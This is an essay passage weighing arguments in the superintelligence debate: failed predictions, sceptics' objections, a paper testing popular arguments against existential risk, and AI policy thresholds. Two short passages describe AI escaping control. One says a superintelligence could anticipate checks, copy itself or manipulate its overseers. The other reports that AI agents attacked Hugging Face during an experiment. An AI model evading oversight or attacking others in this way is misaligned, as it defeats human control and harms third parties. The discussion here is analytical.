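Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, writes that "the tech timeline is littered with apocalyptic warnings" and finds today's alarm about AI excessive. Past false alarms are a reason to be careful, but to conclude that this one is false too, Pitcher must assume that today's warnings share whatever made the old ones wrong.

Mitchell's history includes many failed predictions. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected an early neural network to lead to a computer that could walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious. Carmakers promised self-driving cars for 2020. But Mitchell concludes only that AI is harder than people think and that the path to human-level AI is unclear. A prediction can also miss its deadline and still come true later. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion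 within ten years. It took forty years, and anyone who concluded in 1967 that it would never happen was wrong.

It isn't always clear whether a prediction has failed, either. In 2008 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, predicted that AI would pass the human level in the mid-2020s. Whether he was right depends on how we define human level. A run of clear failures should lower our confidence that superintelligence will ever arrive, but it can also make arrival in the next period more likely, as in the example of the letter in the desk.

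Worried writers sometimes make the opposite mistake and treat people's correct predictions as a reason to believe their other claims. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) describes a small group of experts who have said "insane things" about AI for ten years and have "been proven right". He contrasts them with people who call AI a hoax, and asks whom we should believe.

The record Bregman cites counts against people who call AI a hoax. But many of the successful predictions were about what AI would be able to do, while the next ones are about catastrophe. Being right about capabilities is some evidence of good judgment about catastrophe, but much weaker evidence than a record of predicting catastrophes would be. Bregman's two groups also leave out people such as Lambert, who expects rapid progress but doubts that it leads to general superintelligence.

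### Do sceptics dispute only the speed?

Dan Williams argues that the best sceptics and the people they criticise disagree less than it seems. He divides what he calls the superintelligence perspective into three predictions: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly lead to superintelligence, and that superintelligence will then transform the world very fast. Each prediction combines a view about direction with a view about speed and scale. Williams is broadly sympathetic to scepticism, but says the strongest arguments for it aren't about direction. He thinks the sceptical arguments show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence "more uneven and less powerful", and the transformation more gradual.

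This helps in reading many sceptics. Naam's case against a runaway, for example, is about speed, and he still expects very fast progress. Williams concludes that since no sceptical argument he knows of is decisive, sceptics must allow that the other side might be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

Williams sets out to defend "responsible" scepticism, which excludes anyone who assumes that machines could never reproduce human abilities, so it's less surprising that the sceptics he has in mind accept the direction. The phrase "speed and scale" also understates the importance of scale. A machine that far exceeds the best humans at mathematics and programming but remains mediocre at much else isn't a superintelligence, however fast it came. An objection about unevenness may therefore count against the claim that superintelligence will arrive, as well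 as the claim that it will arrive soon, even when the person raising it accepts the direction.

### Popular arguments against existential risk

Some objections in this debate aren't about any of the four claims. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) wrote out the premises of three arguments from the popular media and tested each one. They take existential risk to mean mainly the risk of human extinction.

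According to the distraction argument, talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI already causes, such as misinformation and bias. Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence for this. Interest in present harms had held steady or grown, and politicians were still passing laws about them. Even if the argument were sound, it would bear on where we should direct our attention, not on how likely superintelligence is, because a true warning can also distract people.

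According to the argument from human frailty, AI becomes dangerous only through human failings such as greed or carelessness, so we should work on those and can mostly ignore superintelligence. One objection is that the argument has a problem whether "frailty" is defined narrowly or broadly. If it covers only familiar failings, some disasters might happen without it, for instance when separate research teams each act sensibly but their results are dangerous in combination. If it covers every mistake anyone could make, the argument becomes trivial, and finding the relevant mistakes may require studying superintelligence.

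The checkpoints argument is that people will have several chances to stop a dangerous superintelligence. Pinker's version is "don't build one". In 2016 the former Google chief Eric Schmidt suggested that people would notice the danger and turn the computers off, though he later became more worried. The argument assumes, for the sake of discussion, that superintelligence might arrive, so it addresses whether superintelligence is inevitable or harmful, not whether it is possible.

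Swoboda and colleagues think trying to check a superintelligence once it exists is unpromising, because it could anticipate the checks, copy itself or manipulate the people in charge. They think checks before anyone builds one are more promising, but people would have to recognise the danger in time and cooperate. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined.

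They conclude that none of the three arguments gives a compelling reason to set existential risk aside. That seems right about the arguments as they reconstruct them, though the critics might have stated them better. One author works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on this risk. The failure of three objections also doesn't show that the risk is large. The paper also finds that both critics and worried researchers use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as if the words meant the same thing.

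### When the charge of confusion is mistaken

Someone who learns to separate the claims may start to see confusion everywhere. Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects it by 2030, largely because current systems are improving so fast at the kind of work that AI research requires. A critic might object that he has used evidence about one method to predict a date.

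Evidence that LLMs will produce superintelligence by 2030 is also evidence that superintelligence will arrive by then, unless it lowers the probability of arrival by other routes by at least as much. If the evidence is that LLMs are learning to do research, it may even make those routes more likely, because an AI that can do research could also work on whatever replaces LLMs.

The premise to examine is whether AI research resembles the fields in which AI has excelled. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, quotes Patel's argument that AI research does resemble them, because developers can check the results and give AI thousands of rounds of practice. Smith also reports an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has required more resources than the last, and that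 new ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. The two sides disagree about evidence, and accusing either of confusion would not help settle the disagreement.

Patel announces superintelligence by 2030 in his subtitle, but in the text he predicts AI "at least as good as the best human experts in every field". A superintelligence has to be far better than those experts, so he needs a further premise about how quickly AI would go from matching them to far surpassing them.

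Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people revised their predicted dates in November after METR's report on Anthropic. Revising a date on evidence from a single company can be reasonable, because the timing claim requires only one developer to succeed. The evidence might still reflect something peculiar to Anthropic, but that concerns its quality.

Sceptics deserve the same treatment. "LLMs are stalling, so superintelligence will come later" is a good form of argument. Ruling out LLMs sharply lowered Ana's probability for the timing claim because she expected little from other methods. You can find out whether someone is confused by asking how much their expected date would change if they learned that LLMs would not lead to superintelligence. Someone who has thought about other methods can give an answer and defend it. If the question makes no sense to them because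 they have never imagined any AI but LLMs, it is fair to call them confused.

### Which claim a policy depends on

The same check works on policies, with one change. A policy can be sensible even if the claim behind it is unlikely, as with the heater and the curtains, so we should ask how likely the claim has to be for the policy's benefits to outweigh its drawbacks.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developers used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. Developers of such models have extra duties, including testing for serious risks and reporting serious incidents. The threshold depends on a claim about method, that the models with the most training are generally the most capable and dangerous, and not on whether superintelligence is possible. This claim has been roughly true of large neural networks, but better algorithms,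 or better software around a model, could make a model with less training just as dangerous.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a similar objection when he vetoed a bill aimed at the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues report that he argued smaller, specialised models could be equally disruptive or more so. People could support the EU's threshold, or think it measures the wrong thing, whether they expect superintelligence next year or are certain it will never arrive.

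The case for banning superintelligence, as the Future of Life Institute's petition proposes, depends on a conditional version of the arrival claim, that someone might well build it unless governments prevent them. It can't depend on the claim that superintelligence *will* arrive, because supporters of the ban hope to make that claim false, and it doesn't assume that superintelligence would come from LLMs. According to one of Newport's commenters, Yudkowsky and Soares's book also calls for a ban on more powerful LLMs, on the grounds that the next upgrade might become superintelligent. The commenter prefers to ban only superintelligence, because stopping better LLMs would deprive people of products they already expect to have. To justify the wider ban, its supporters have to show a serious chance that LLMs will become superintelligent soon or that developers will fail to notice when they are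 close.

Newport wants governments to rein in the companies that build the largest LLMs, and his main reason doesn't depend on any of the four claims. He points to the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an experiment he calls reckless. He blames the companies' pursuit of superintelligence, which can cause harm whether or not they succeed. People who consider superintelligence impossible and people who expect it by 2030 could therefore both support him. They might disagree about his assurance that slowing these companies wouldn't stall AI progress in general, since that depends on how much of the progress comes from LLMs.
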